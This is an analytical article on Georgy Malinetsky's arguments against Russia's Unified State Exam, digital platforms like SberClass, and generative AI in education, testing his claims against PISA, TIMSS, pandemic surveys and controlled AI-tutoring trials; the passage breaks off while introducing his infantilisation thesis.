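# Georgy Malinetsky on AI, education and the decline of human thinking

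## Malinetsky and his case against Russia's exam reform

Georgy Malinetsky is a Russian mathematician and a persistent critic of his country's education policy. He heads the department that models nonlinear processes at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, and has also directed a research centre at Moscow University for the Humanities. For three decades he has argued that reform is destroying the mathematical and scientific competence that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. Lately he has extended the argument to artificial intelligence. He fears that adults who never learned to judge for themselves will leave their judgement to machines, a decline he calls infantilisation.

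He usually makes this case with co-authors. He and Vladimir Ivanov wrote a book on Russian technology, education and science that reached its third edition in 2020. His fullest statement on schools is *Russia's Educational Challenge* (2022), an article he wrote with Galina Novikova, a psychologist who trains teachers at Moscow State University. AI is the main subject of *Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution in Culture* (2025), which he wrote with Tatiana Akhromeeva and Svetlana Toropygina, two members of his department. He and Andrei Podlazov wrote a 2011 paper about the national school exam.

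### Synergetics and the forecast of the 1990s

Malinetsky's field is synergetics, the theory of self-organisation. The German physicist Hermann Haken coined the name from Greek words for "joint" and "action". Researchers in the field ask how order arises among many interacting parts without outside direction, and why the whole has properties that none of the parts has. One of their main ideas is that a few leading variables, called order parameters, come to determine how everything else in a complex system behaves, so whoever finds them can ignore most of the detail. At the Keldysh Institute, the subject developed around the mathematician Sergei Kurdyumov. Malinetsky edited the institute's *Horizons of Synergetics* (2019), a volume devoted to Kurdyumov's school.

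Population growth shows the method at work. A species with plenty of food grows according to Thomas Malthus's equation, dN/dt = αN, where the growth of the population N is proportional to N itself. Human numbers rose faster than that for most of history. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa, another of Malinetsky's collaborators, proposed instead

dN/dt = N² / (K²τ)

where K, about 67,000, is the effective size of a group that acts collectively, and τ, about 42 years, is a time scale of human life. Because growth depends on the square of N, the solution N = K²τ / (t_f − t) heads for infinity at a definite date t_f, which Malinetsky and colleagues put at 2025. For 1950 the formula gives 2.5 billion people, close to the truth. For 2020 it gives almost 38 billion. They treat such laws as approximations, and note that growth has in fact slowed sharply within a single lifetime.

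Anyone can check an equation like that, but most of Malinetsky's recent writing on schools can't be checked in the same way. He and his co-authors use the vocabulary of self-organisation and want teachers to concentrate on order parameters, but in the 2022 and 2025 articles they name no order parameter for the school system and fit no equation to it.

He did once help build such a model, for universities. In *Modelling of High School Development* (1996), Akhromeeva, Kashchenko and four colleagues, including Malinetsky, divided Russia's university teachers by age and professional group and calculated how the groups would change. ("High school" is a literal translation of the Russian term for higher education.) They found that the harm done by education policy would last about 50 years, even if the economic reforms of the day turned out as well as possible. The effects last so long in a model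 of this sort because a lecturer whom nobody hires at 25 is missing at 45, when he should be training his successors. In a second model they compared ways of dividing money among institutions, and concluded that the best policy in a crisis was to pick an elite group in science and technology and protect it.

The 1996 model looks like the calculation behind a forecast that Malinetsky still cites. Malinetsky and colleagues recall that thirty years ago one of them predicted that Russian universities would soon struggle to find a strong *dotsent*, roughly an associate professor. They cite the book he wrote with Kapitsa and Kurdyumov, *Synergetics and Forecasts of the Future*. The model's date and subject fit, but its connection with the book is an inference. They report that the prediction came true and that the reforms "washed out" this rank of teacher, but they give no count of such teachers,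 then or now.

Koronovsky, Strikhanov and colleagues (2001) shared his worry and set out to model the same ageing profession, Russia's university staff, by a different method. They used staffing statistics to derive a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state step by step under fixed rules. *New Researches in Systems Analysis and Computation Modeling of Russian Educational Strategy* (Akhromeeva, Kapustin and colleagues, 2001), whose fourteen authors included Malinetsky and Podlazov, addressed the reforms then under discussion.

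The national exam did not exist in 1996. If strong lecturers did become scarce when the model predicted, that supports the model and counts somewhat against blaming the exam for the state of the universities.

### What the exam replaced

Until the 2000s, Russian school-leavers sat two sets of exams within about a month, one at school and one at their chosen university, which set and marked its own papers. In November 2004, while the replacement, the EGE, was still on trial, officials, rectors and head teachers argued over it at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, which published extracts from the transcript as *Materials of the Discussion on the Results and Prospects of the EGE* (2004). G. G. Kantorovich, a vice-rector there, described the old system's main defect. The law let applicants try for any number of universities, but in practice they could try for only one because each held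 its exams in person over the same few weeks. He added that everybody knew about the corruption.

The Unified State Exam, or EGE from its Russian initials, replaced both with one national set of papers. It became the standard form of final assessment in 2009, according to Palt's *The Influence of the EGE on the Level of Secondary and Higher Education*. Mathematics and Russian are compulsory, and applicants add whatever subjects their chosen university requires. Palt writes that the exam's backers say it gave all school-leavers an equal start, reduced bribery and private tutoring, made applying cheaper and simpler, and provided an objective measure of knowledge.

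Eduard Dneprov, a member of the Russian Academy of Education, thinks little of the exam, but he traces it to a plan for student funding, whereas Malinetsky explains it in terms of geopolitics. In *The Unified State Exam: Designs and Results*, Dneprov writes that in early 2000 economists were designing vouchers that would carry state money to individual students. They needed a number to decide how much each student should get, and an exam score could provide it.

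### The charges

Malinetsky traces the damage to a change in educational philosophy that came before the exam. He and Novikova write that in Soviet schools a mathematics teacher's standing depended on how well he knew the subject and could teach it, while a pupil's standing depended on the problems he could solve. The whole country used one ordinary textbook and one harder one in each subject. They call this subject-centred schooling. Around the time of perestroika, it gave way to a person-centred approach, which they attribute to the psychologist Alexander Asmolov. They quote his slogan, "from a culture of utility to a culture of dignity", and take it to mean that it no longer matters whether the pupil or teacher knows anything, as long as the pupil develops and acquires "competences" that nobody can measure.

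Few reformers would accept that interpretation. Viktor Bolotov gives a fairer version of their view. He was a deputy education minister from 1992 to 2004 and then headed the federal education inspectorate until 2008, and Russians know him as the "father of the EGE". In a newspaper column reprinted in his collection *Jumping Out of the Rut*, Bolotov (2021) grants that a school can make children memorise the right formulas and definitions, as Soviet schools did. He doubts that knowledge imposed in this way changes what children believe or how they act, and he wants teachers to train them to weigh conflicting accounts. He is writing about history, and his argument is much weaker for a topic like fractions. Bolotov also disputes that Soviet schools were uniform, saying that a provincial child who moved to an elite school in a big city struggled even though both schools used the same books.

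The second charge is that drilling for the exam has displaced teaching. Malinetsky and his colleagues hope that Russia will abolish the exam and forget it, along with the training for it, like a bad dream; the Russian word they use for training is the one for training animals. They offer no evidence that drilling has displaced teaching, but it is plausible, and the exam's opponents warned of it early. At the 2004 debate M. V. Mironov, a vice-rector of Moscow State University, said that some schools would reorganise themselves to coach pupils for the tests. The state then gave schools a further reason to do so, because, as Rimsky points out in *The EGE Contributes to the Growth of Corruption in the Education System*, officials also use the scores to judge how well regions, cities and districts run their schools. Teachers, heads and regional education offices can therefore all gain from higher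 scores, whatever pupils have learned.

These two charges are in some tension, because a school that cared only for personal growth would be unlikely to organise its last years around tests in subjects such as mathematics and Russian. Malinetsky avoids the conflict by denying that the tests measure knowledge, so his case depends largely on the quality of the exam papers. He and Novikova want teachers to grade pupils by written problem-solving and oral exams, "not tests".

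Finally, Malinetsky and colleagues argue that the damage reaches higher education, because Russia is trying to give a university education to people who lack a secondary one. They say that only 5–10% of schools teach acceptably and that more than half of pupils use private tutors, but they give no source for either figure. The first resembles an estimate that Malinetsky and Novikova quote from an interview with the mathematician Alexei Savvateev, who put at least 90% of schools in a "mass" sector that he pronounced dead. Savvateev's estimate is an impression and would need a survey to confirm it.

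They have a better argument about responsibility. Under the exam, the people who choose the students no longer have to turn them into engineers, so nobody answers for a bad choice. Moscow State University held much the same view at the 2004 debate, where Mironov offered to accept EGE scores in secondary subjects if the university could set its own exam in the main ones. Even Yaroslav Kuzminov, the Higher School of Economics rector and an advocate of the exam, agreed that the top universities would see too many applicants with 97 to 100 points and would need another way to choose among them.

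In 2022, Malinetsky and Novikova claimed that the exam ruined both school and university. They cited the 2011 paper with Podlazov as support but repeated none of its data. That paper's title calls the exam a "catalyst" of the crisis in Russian education, which implies that the exam sped up a crisis already under way. This is a more modest claim than the 2022 one, and easier to believe given the forecast of 1996.

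### The defenders' answer, and a mathematician's objection

The exam's defenders argued mainly about fairness. Vladimir Filippov, then an aide to the prime minister, told the 2004 debate that polls had found an overwhelming majority in favour of replacing the old entrance exams with something transparent. When another speaker suggested letting applicants choose between the EGE and a university's own exam, Filippov, himself a rector, objected that everyone with connections would go to the rector and get in, while those who relied on their EGE scores would not. The fairness argument also covered provincial pupils, who could use a single exam to apply to several universities without travelling to each. Kuzminov thought that if the top universities added a round of their own, the state should pay the fares of applicants from remote regions.

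This is a serious reply, and Malinetsky does not really answer it. He would give rectors back the power to select students, along with the responsibility, but he and his co-authors do not explain in their 2022 and 2025 articles what would stop the bribery from coming back.

The exam's defenders promised too much. Officials said it would wipe out corruption in admissions altogether, as Vladimir Rimsky of INDEM, a Russian foundation, recalls in *Unified State Exams Have Led to New Forms of Corruption in the Higher Education System*. At the 2004 debate, V. A. Khlebnikov, who ran the ministry's own testing centre, said that administrators, parents and pupils all wanted high scores, that violations were hard to catch, and that punishing them was almost impossible. Kadnevsky and Polezhaev, in *Unsolved Problems of the Unified Exam*, report that critics complained between 2009 and 2013 of poor questions,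 copying, mobile phones in the exam room, and papers leaking onto the internet. At least some of the cheating had moved from the admissions office to the exam hall. In 2014 the ministry had to lower the pass mark in two subjects.

Olympiads, the competitions for gifted pupils that many of the exam's critics prefer, turned out to be no safer. Mironov told the same meeting that when Moscow State University offered to admit winners of regional olympiads without an exam, the number of winners became unreasonably high.

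The defenders had less evidence for the quality of the exam papers. Bolotov reported to the 2004 debate that a commission at St Petersburg University, whose rector had doubted the exam, found the Russian-language papers in line with the aims of school teaching. The sharpest objections concern mathematics. Avanesov, in *Mistaken Goals, Deplorable Results*, used data from the 2010 mathematics exam to argue that the papers only imitate educational measurement. Neretin (2016), in *Unified State Exam and Agony of School Mathematics*, examined the 2016 sample paper for the harder "profile" version and concluded that school mathematics cannot exist alongside an exam of this kind. Yuri Neretin is a mathematician at Moscow State University, and his criticism is independent of Malinetsky's and does not rely on a theory about Asmolov or foreign governments. It is based on the questions pupils face,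 so other mathematicians can check it line by line, and the ministry could begin to address it by writing a different paper.

### Did Russian pupils get worse?

Malinetsky's main numerical evidence is PISA, the test with which the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, measures how well 15-year-olds apply what they have learned. About 600,000 pupils sat it in 2018. He has used the results at least three times. In Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2021), *Universities and Self-Organisation*, Russia's place just below thirtieth serves to show that thirty years of reform have thrown its schools far back. The two later articles add tables:

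| PISA 2018, as Malinetsky and his co-authors give it | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 523 (8th) | 530 (4th) |
| Latvia | 496 (26th) | 481 (29th) |
| Russia | 488 (30th) | 478 (33rd) |
| Belarus | 472 (38th) | 471 (37th) |
| Ukraine | 453 (43rd) | 469 (38th) |
| OECD average | 489 | 489 |

Malinetsky and Novikova call the Russian scores substantially lower than the OECD average. The gap is 11 points in science and one point in mathematics, the subject Malinetsky cares about most. The one-point gap is well within the survey's margin of error.

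In 2025, Malinetsky and colleagues concluded from the mathematics table that over thirty years the countries of the NATO bloc had managed to defeat the Soviet school system in all the post-Soviet states. The table does not support this. Estonia, a former Soviet republic, ranks eighth, ahead of the Netherlands and Poland, and Latvia is also above the OECD average. Both belong to NATO. Three years earlier, Malinetsky and Novikova had remarked that Estonia's school system deserved separate discussion, but they did not provide one. A list of scores also cannot show who caused them. Malinetsky and colleagues add that the post-Soviet countries carried out different reforms. If so, a poor result common to most of these countries is weak evidence against any one reform, including the Russian exam.

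A table for a single year cannot show a decline without an earlier measure to compare it with, and Russia barely had one. Yefim Rachevsky, a Moscow head teacher, said in the 2004 debate that the country had never had an objective measure of what its pupils learned, in Soviet times or since. Khlebnikov said that national surveys of attainment took place once every ten years and were rushed. Soviet schools may well have been better, but no comparable test recorded it.

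Russia's mathematics scores in the OECD's results did not fall after the exam became compulsory in 2009. Russia scored 468 in 2003, 476 in 2006, 468 in 2009, 482 in 2012, 494 in 2015 and 488 in 2018, and took no part in the 2022 round. The 2018 score, which Malinetsky cites as proof of collapse, is 20 points higher than the 2009 score.

The results of TIMSS, an older international study of mathematics and science, are even more awkward for his argument. TIMSS tests the content that schools teach, which is close to his subject-centred ideal, while PISA is nearer to the "competences" he mocks. Russian eighth-graders' mathematics scores fell from 526 in 1999 to 508 in 2003, but the exam was still an experiment then. They later scored 512 in 2007, 539 in 2011, 538 in 2015 and 543 in 2019.

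The exam should not be credited with the rise, because pupils take TIMSS at about 14 and PISA at 15, some years before they sit the EGE, and coaching for it probably affects their mathematics mostly in the last two years of school. TIMSS Advanced, which tests final-year pupils, is a better guide. Russian pupils on its most intensive mathematics courses scored 561 in 2008 and 540 in 2015. The timing of this fall fits Malinetsky's case against the 2009 reform, and these are the teenagers from whom departments of physics and mathematics recruit, so it is better evidence for him than anything in his own tables. But these are only two readings of a small group, and many things besides the exam changed in those seven years. The pattern is also odd given his account, since he and Savvateev describe a few excellent schools above a dead mass, while in these tests ordinary eighth-graders improved and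 the best final-year mathematicians slipped.

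## Digital classrooms and distance lessons in Russian schools

In the 2020s Malinetsky turned from the exam and what schools test to who, or what, should teach. Malinetsky and Novikova write that the leaders of the Higher School of Economics spent years promising a future of recorded lectures, electronic books and electronic tests. They recall a talk about a "digital university" whose designers had managed to digitise everyone except the rector, the chief accountant and the cleaners. In their view, when the pandemic sent pupils home, everyone could see that the promises were empty.

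### SberClass

Their main example is SberClass, an online learning platform that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, built for schools. They say that on 1 September 2020, with the education ministry's approval, schools in 65 regions started using it as an "experiment" that was voluntary in name only. They also ask what the bank's head, German Gref, has to do with education.

In January 2019 Vladimir Putin told the government to work with Sberbank and the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a state-backed body that promotes new projects, on a trial of personalised digital learning in at least five regions. Sberbank's developers reproduce the order in *School Digital Platform* (2020), a presentation about the forerunner of SberClass. Fifteen schools in five regions took part in 2019/20, with material in twelve subjects for years 5 to 8. The developers wanted 2,000 schools for the following year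 and said that more than 50 regions had applied.

The figure of 65 regions is therefore plausible, but it makes the experiment sound bigger than it was. Even if Sberbank met its target, the experiment covered about 30 schools per region and roughly one in twenty schools in Russia.

On SberClass, a pupil sets goals and picks tasks at one of several levels of difficulty. Spider-web charts track progress in school subjects and in "soft" and digital skills. The developers begin their case for the platform with Russia's flat scores on PISA, the same test that Malinetsky uses against the reformers. He thinks that schools stopped taking subjects seriously, while the developers think that schools teach every child the same way and bore many of them. SberClass is a very pure form of person-centred schooling, and Malinetsky is right to see it as a continuation of the philosophy he opposes.

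The developers had little evidence that it worked. They reported teachers' opinions from the trial but no test results. Of the teachers, 68% said they had more material for effective teaching, and 73% saw clearer goals among their pupils. Only 40% thought they were using their working time more efficiently, although the developers were promising to save them time. One teacher said, as praise, that parents were complaining they could not get a child away from the computer until the child had finished the tasks.

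Sberbank's education company published a technical description of SberClass in 2022, and its board was still approving company policies in June 2026. It is unclear how many schools still use the platform. The company now promotes other products, including an AI assistant for teachers that prepares worksheets and measures how much each person talks in a lesson. Ten schools in the Leningrad region began using the bank's AI services and biometric entry system in September 2026, according to CNews (2026). Meanwhile, the state has been expanding its own platform, My School. All schools in the Chelyabinsk region were due to move to it that month, according to a local school's notice to parents.

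### Did anyone propose to replace teachers?

Malinetsky and Novikova quote Gref as saying that the whole model of education, from kindergarten to university, must change, and that Russia was still reproducing an "absolutely unfit" Soviet model that stuffed children with knowledge. He wanted schools to teach skills. Malinetsky and Novikova reply that this would produce "people of one button".

The most damaging words that Ivanov and Malinetsky print come from the interview in which Savvateev pronounced mass schooling dead. He describes Gref running around promising screens and SberClasses and announcing that "your teachers aren't needed, they're already obsolete". This is Savvateev's mocking paraphrase. Four years later, *Social and Humanitarian Contexts of Artificial Intelligence* (Ivanov and Malinetsky, 2026) reprinted the passage but added that Gref runs around "with his opinion", so a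 reader could easily take what follows for a quotation. The paper cites no statement by Gref that teachers are unnecessary.

Sberbank's developers wanted the teacher to stop being a "lecturer and controller" and become a mentor who organises pupils' work and guides them through information. They kept the face-to-face lesson as the main place for asking questions and working out answers together. They also offered to share the bank's recruitment methods with schools that could not find teachers, which suggests they did not aim to do without them.

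Ivanov and Malinetsky make the same accusation against the Higher School of Economics, writing that its leaders believed computers would replace people. They give no source for this either. Kuzminov, by then the university's former rector, took the opposite view in a published conversation, *We Should Foster a Culture of Critical Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence* (Kazakova and Kuzminov, 2025). He said AI would not replace the emotional side of a teacher's work and doubted it could soon do a tutor's job. He also called the Soviet school harmonious in its own way, with a strong grounding in the exact sciences for everybody, though he thought nobody could bring it back. But he was speaking five years after the school closures, so his comments don't show what the university promised before them.

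A stronger version of Malinetsky's worry doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A mentor needs to know less mathematics than a lecturer does, so a school with no mathematics teacher has an incentive to put pupils in front of a platform, ask any available adult to supervise, and keep its timetable full. Savvateev (2023), in *Manifesto for Saving the Mass School in Russia*, interprets this as the real purpose of the digital strategy that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed. He thinks the strategy would cover the shortage of teachers with video lessons, remote consultations and artificial intelligence.

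### Dialogue and monologue

Malinetsky and Novikova mainly argue that people should learn from people, not from machines. In their view, education is a dialogue, while distance teaching is a monologue, and a worse one than pupils had before.

They do not explain why dialogue matters, but one reason is that a teacher who hears a pupil add fractions by adding the denominators can stop and try another explanation, while a recorded lecturer can't. Savvateev also thinks a child left alone with a screen won't watch even the greatest lecture.

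This is a good argument against recordings. It is weaker against a live video lesson in which pupils can ask questions, and it makes the ordinary classroom look better than it is. Elena Kazakova, who heads the Institute of Pedagogy at St Petersburg State University, told Kuzminov about a study, well known since Soviet times, in which pupils spent no more than five or six minutes of a school day actively speaking and thinking. If that is right, pupils in Soviet schools also spent most of their lessons listening to a monologue.

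In the survey that Malinetsky cites, only 50.2% of Russian pupils said they used their devices for online lessons during the school closures in spring 2020. The rest received tasks and sent back their answers. The closures were therefore mostly a test of improvised homework, so we can't use them to judge whether a planned platform helps when a teacher is in the room.

Ivanov and Malinetsky write of "two years" of distance lessons that most teachers and pupils consider wasted. Two years is an exaggeration for schools. The nationwide closure began in March 2020 and lasted until the end of that school year. Pupils returned in September, though some regions were already sending schools back into quarantine, as The Moscow Times (2020) reported. Later closures varied from place to place.

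### The survey of 2020

Malinetsky and Novikova's main evidence of harm is a survey of 30,000 pupils in 79 regions. They report borderline negative psychological reactions in 83.3% of the pupils and depressive states in 42.2%. Kuchma, Sedova and colleagues, researchers at the health ministry's national children's health centre, published the survey in *Daily Life and Well-being of Children and Adolescents Learning Remotely* (2020). They collected anonymous answers through an online form from 29,779 pupils in years 5 to 11 between 27 April and 26 May 2020. The original gives the share with borderline reactions as 83.8%, so Malinetsky and Novikova made a small copying error.

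The larger problem is that the percentages come from the children's answers to lists of complaints, without a doctor's examination. The researchers used a formula to turn the answers into probable syndromes. The complaints included trouble waking in the morning, which 32.4% reported, and mood changes during the day, which 31.6% reported. "Borderline" here means short of illness. The researchers write that depressive symptoms "can be presumed" in 42.2% of the pupils, which is well short of a diagnosis.

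Other answers in the same survey are much calmer:

| What pupils reported in spring 2020 | Share |
|---|---|
| Excellent or good health | 71.5% |
| No change in their psychological state | 54.0% |
| Low or depressed mood most of the time | 13.1% |
| A better attitude to school than before | 27.4% |
| A worse attitude to school than before | 25.8% |
| Finding isolation at home unbearable | 21.2% |

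The survey had no comparison group. Only 252 of the pupils said they were still going to school, and nobody had asked these children the same questions before the epidemic. The one comparison Kuchma and colleagues make with ordinary times doesn't support Malinetsky. In their survey, 28.5% of pupils rated their health as only satisfactory or poor, exactly the same share as in surveys of Russian pupils in 2013–14.

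Kuchma and colleagues could not separate the effects of on-screen lessons from those of lockdown, because both began in the same weeks. Most of the children were confined to home, 68.3% walked outdoors less, and many had reason to be frightened. The paper mentions a British survey in which 60% of children worried that relatives would fall ill, a fear that better lessons would not have removed. The researchers could have compared pupils who had live online lessons with those who only received tasks, but they report no such comparison.

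Kuchma and colleagues have stronger evidence about eyes and devices. About 31% of the pupils had a pattern of complaints typical of computer eye strain, and 73.1% had used a smartphone for lessons, on a screen far smaller than the health rules for electronic textbooks allow. They conclude that smartphones should not be used in teaching and that schools need safe equipment and limits on its use, but they do not call for an end to digital lessons.

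### What pupils lost

The evidence on learning is closer to Malinetsky's view than the evidence on mental health. The best early study came from the Netherlands, where primary pupils sit national tests twice a year. *Learning Loss Due to School Closures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) compared about 350,000 children's progress across an eight-week closure with progress over the same months in earlier years. The loss equalled about a fifth of a school year, roughly the length of the closure, so the average child learned little or nothing at home despite the country's excellent internet connections. Children of less educated parents lost considerably more.

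Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) later combined 42 studies from 15 countries, not including Russia, and estimated an average loss of about 35% of a school year's learning.

The one useful before-and-after measure for Russia is PIRLS, an international reading test for fourth-graders. Russia scored 581 in 2016, the highest of any country, and 567 in 2021, when the children taking it had spent part of the previous year at home. The fall was real, but it only returned Russia to its 2011 level and left it near the top of the table. Scores also fell in most other countries. Average marks in the national exam are less informative. Savvateev warns that they hardly change from year to year because the topics stay the same and schools coach pupils for them.

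These studies give good reason to keep schools open and to distrust anyone who offers distance lessons as an equal substitute. They provide little evidence about a pupil who uses a screen for twenty minutes in a class with a competent teacher, which is closer to what Sberbank was proposing.

### The missing teachers

Ivanov and Malinetsky list a "paradox of removing the teacher" among the dangers of AI. They cite a trade union's estimate that Russian schools are short of 250,000 teachers, compared with 681,693 working teachers. They also cite Savvateev's estimate that between a third and a half of teaching posts are vacant, so the lessons don't take place.

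The two estimates don't match. If schools need 250,000 more teachers on top of 681,693, about 27% of the places are vacant, which is below even Savvateev's lower figure. The union's count of teachers also looks too low. Official statistics generally put the number of schoolteachers at a little over a million, so the union may have left out a large group, such as primary teachers. With a million teachers, the same shortage would leave about a fifth of the places vacant. Savvateev said in the interview that he could not be more precise. In his manifesto, which first appeared in January 2022, he writes more cautiously of an acute shortage in many regions, "sometimes up to half".

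Lessons can go ahead despite a shortage of teachers if colleagues cover the vacant posts, so the shortage leads to exhaustion rather than empty classrooms. Malinetsky and Novikova quote the mathematics teacher Sergei Rukshin's figure that the average Russian teacher does the work of 1.7 posts. Savvateev demands that the ministry publish how many schools lack teachers in each subject, along with teachers' real workloads and pay, which could clear up much of the uncertainty about the shortage.

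Savvateev blames the teacher shortage on low pay, paperwork, burnout and the profession's poor standing, and says that a score of 35 out of 100 in the national exam is usually enough to apply to a teacher-training university. These problems are older than SberClass, so digital lessons did not cause the shortage. Sberbank's developers themselves included a 2017 survey in which teachers named paperwork as a pressing problem more than twice as often as they named unmotivated pupils. Digital lessons may still prolong the shortage, since an official who can use a video when there is no teacher for a lesson is under less pressure to raise salaries. Neither Savvateev nor Malinetsky shows that this has happened.

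Savvateev would allow digital tools as optional, experimental aids, with companies competing to supply them. He disagrees with Malinetsky about the national exam, which he does not want abolished immediately. In his manifesto, he predicted that in "literally five years" only elite schools would really function. That period ends next month, and ordinary schools are still open, but his claim was about whether they teach, which is harder to check.

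Ivanov and Malinetsky now cite a May 2024 news item for the claim that more than half of pupils have private tutors. They add that 67% of teachers consider tutoring necessary and that 37% tutor in their spare time. Savvateev cites expert estimates that the market grew from about 30 billion roubles in 2017 to more than 100 billion in 2021. Families were paying for tutors even though free video lessons were available, which gives some support to Malinetsky's view of dialogue. Some of these tutors had left teaching jobs in schools, and Savvateev hopes to staff the schools partly by winning them back.

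## Generative AI and the ability to think unaided

A video lesson replaces the teacher's explanation but leaves the exercises to the pupil. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or solutions on request, can do the exercises too. Malinetsky only recently added this to his argument.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem*, Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020) worried mostly about automated weapons, unemployment and surveillance. They also complained that the internet gives people a reflex to google instead of thinking, remembering or guessing. But they ended by hoping that AI could serve as a mirror and help people understand themselves.

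The later articles are gloomier, and one forecast became stronger. In 2020 the three authors reported an estimate by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that AI would be technically able to replace 40–50% of American workers within 10 to 15 years. In 2025 Malinetsky and colleagues predicted that half of American workers would actually lose their present work, also within 10 to 15 years. The newspaper *Zavtra* published Malinetsky's column "AI Civilisation" in November 2024.

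### Copying instead of understanding

Ivanov and Malinetsky write that copying is much easier than understanding. They say a teacher one of them knows is alarmed that AI can now solve olympiad problems for schoolchildren, and that many teachers don't know what to do next. They also report that future programmers at the Higher School of Economics have split into two groups, one relying on AI and the other trying to learn the craft. They don't say how large the groups are or how they know about the split.

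Their only figure, taken from the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, is that Russians spent 158 million roubles on hidden earpieces from online marketplaces during the 2025 exam season. This is good evidence of demand for cheating but poor evidence about AI, since the person speaking through the earpiece may be a friend with a textbook. Critics were already complaining about phones in the exam room in 2009.

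The teacher is right about olympiads. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Ivanov and Malinetsky were less well informed about programming. An OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, but they said in early 2026 that AI does programming "not too well yet".

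The remark is less convincing now than when it was made. Hobbyists now use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. In mathematics, AI systems have moved from olympiad problems to open research problems.

All this makes Malinetsky's worry about copying more serious. A pupil's phone can solve almost any mathematics problem a school sets, so the effect on pupils who use it this way matters a great deal.

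### Three trials

The best-known experiment partly supports him. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their notes and textbook, with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers.

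| Compared with pupils using only notes and textbook | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% better | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chat often just asked for the answer and didn't realise they had learned less. In the Russian review *Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Ivanko (2025) cites the trial as evidence that generative AI harms learning because pupils stop working independently. The review leaves out the tutor, which did no measurable harm or good, despite very high practice scores. A company that advertises its product with pupils' practice results therefore gives schools little evidence that it helps pupils learn.

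GPT-4 also got about half the practice problems wrong when it had no solutions to work from. Some of the damage may therefore have come from bad explanations, which a 2026 model would seldom give. But a pupil whose assistant is nearly always right has less reason to check it.

*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial, which found a clear benefit. Each of 194 Harvard students took one physics lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Half used the tutor in the first week and the other half in the second. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes on a lesson that took an hour in class.

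This result challenges Malinetsky's principle that people should learn from people, because the AI tutor outperformed a lively class rather than a recorded monologue. But the study covered only two lessons, with a test right after each, and Harvard students may need less supervision than 13-year-olds.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the example of the divided programming students. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished only a couple of minutes sooner and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. The researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells such assistants and so had no obvious interest in this result.

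Scores seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more, while those who handed the work over to it scored below 40%. The programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway. Still, Ivanov and Malinetsky's division between those who rely on AI and those who learn is too simple, since some of the best learners used AI.

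The trials fit his claim that copying gets in the way of understanding. But they don't support a general claim that AI makes pupils worse at thinking, and none followed participants for years.

### Chess and Go

Malinetsky also thinks that people lose a skill, or at least the culture around it, once machines surpass them. Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov wrote in 2020 that computers had ruined chess and that interest in it had fallen catastrophically. Malinetsky and colleagues have also declared chess culture finished, dating its end to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. They describe chess since then as "intellectual striptease", in which spectators look up the best move on their phones and watch to see whether the grandmaster will find it.

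The quarrel is partly personal. They recall that the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik came to the Keldysh Institute to propose a chess program, and one of them objected categorically because chess was a game for people.

He is right about the spectators, but wrong that interest in chess has declined. The international federation, FIDE, rated a few tens of thousands of players in the late 1990s and rates several hundred thousand now, although some of the growth came from its decision to rate weaker players. The website Chess.com passed 100 million accounts in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, but a dying game would not attract so many. A boom began in 2020, the year of the article, with the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Chess may well matter less in Russia than it did in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet state had funded much of its prestige,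 and that support collapsed six years before Kasparov lost.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Because a program judged the moves, a player who memorised a program's openings would score better without understanding more. The rise therefore probably overstates what players learned, though it is still the opposite of a decline.

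Malinetsky's case is stronger if he means that the game lost some of its point. Lee retired in 2019 and said that even the best human player would now face an opponent nobody could defeat. Many younger professionals evidently disagree, since they train with the programs every day.

In the articles of 2025 and 2026, Malinetsky and his co-authors also write, incorrectly, that the creators of the program that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, in May 2017 gave it the rules and no human games. That program, AlphaGo Master, began by training on human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The articles' description fits AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. Zero would have supported Malinetsky's argument better, because it learned from the rules alone and then beat Master by 89 games to 11.

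### Adults who behave like children

Malinetsky's broadest charge is infantilisation. He and his colleagues explain it with the theory of Eric Berne, an American psychiatrist who held that every personality contains a Child, a Parent and an Adult. In their summary, the Child believes that someone else, such as a spouse, a boss or the president, knows what to do. He obeys that person and expects protection in return. The Parent does what the family has always done. The Adult sees that circumstances have changed, deals with the problems he is responsible for, and takes the blame if he fails.

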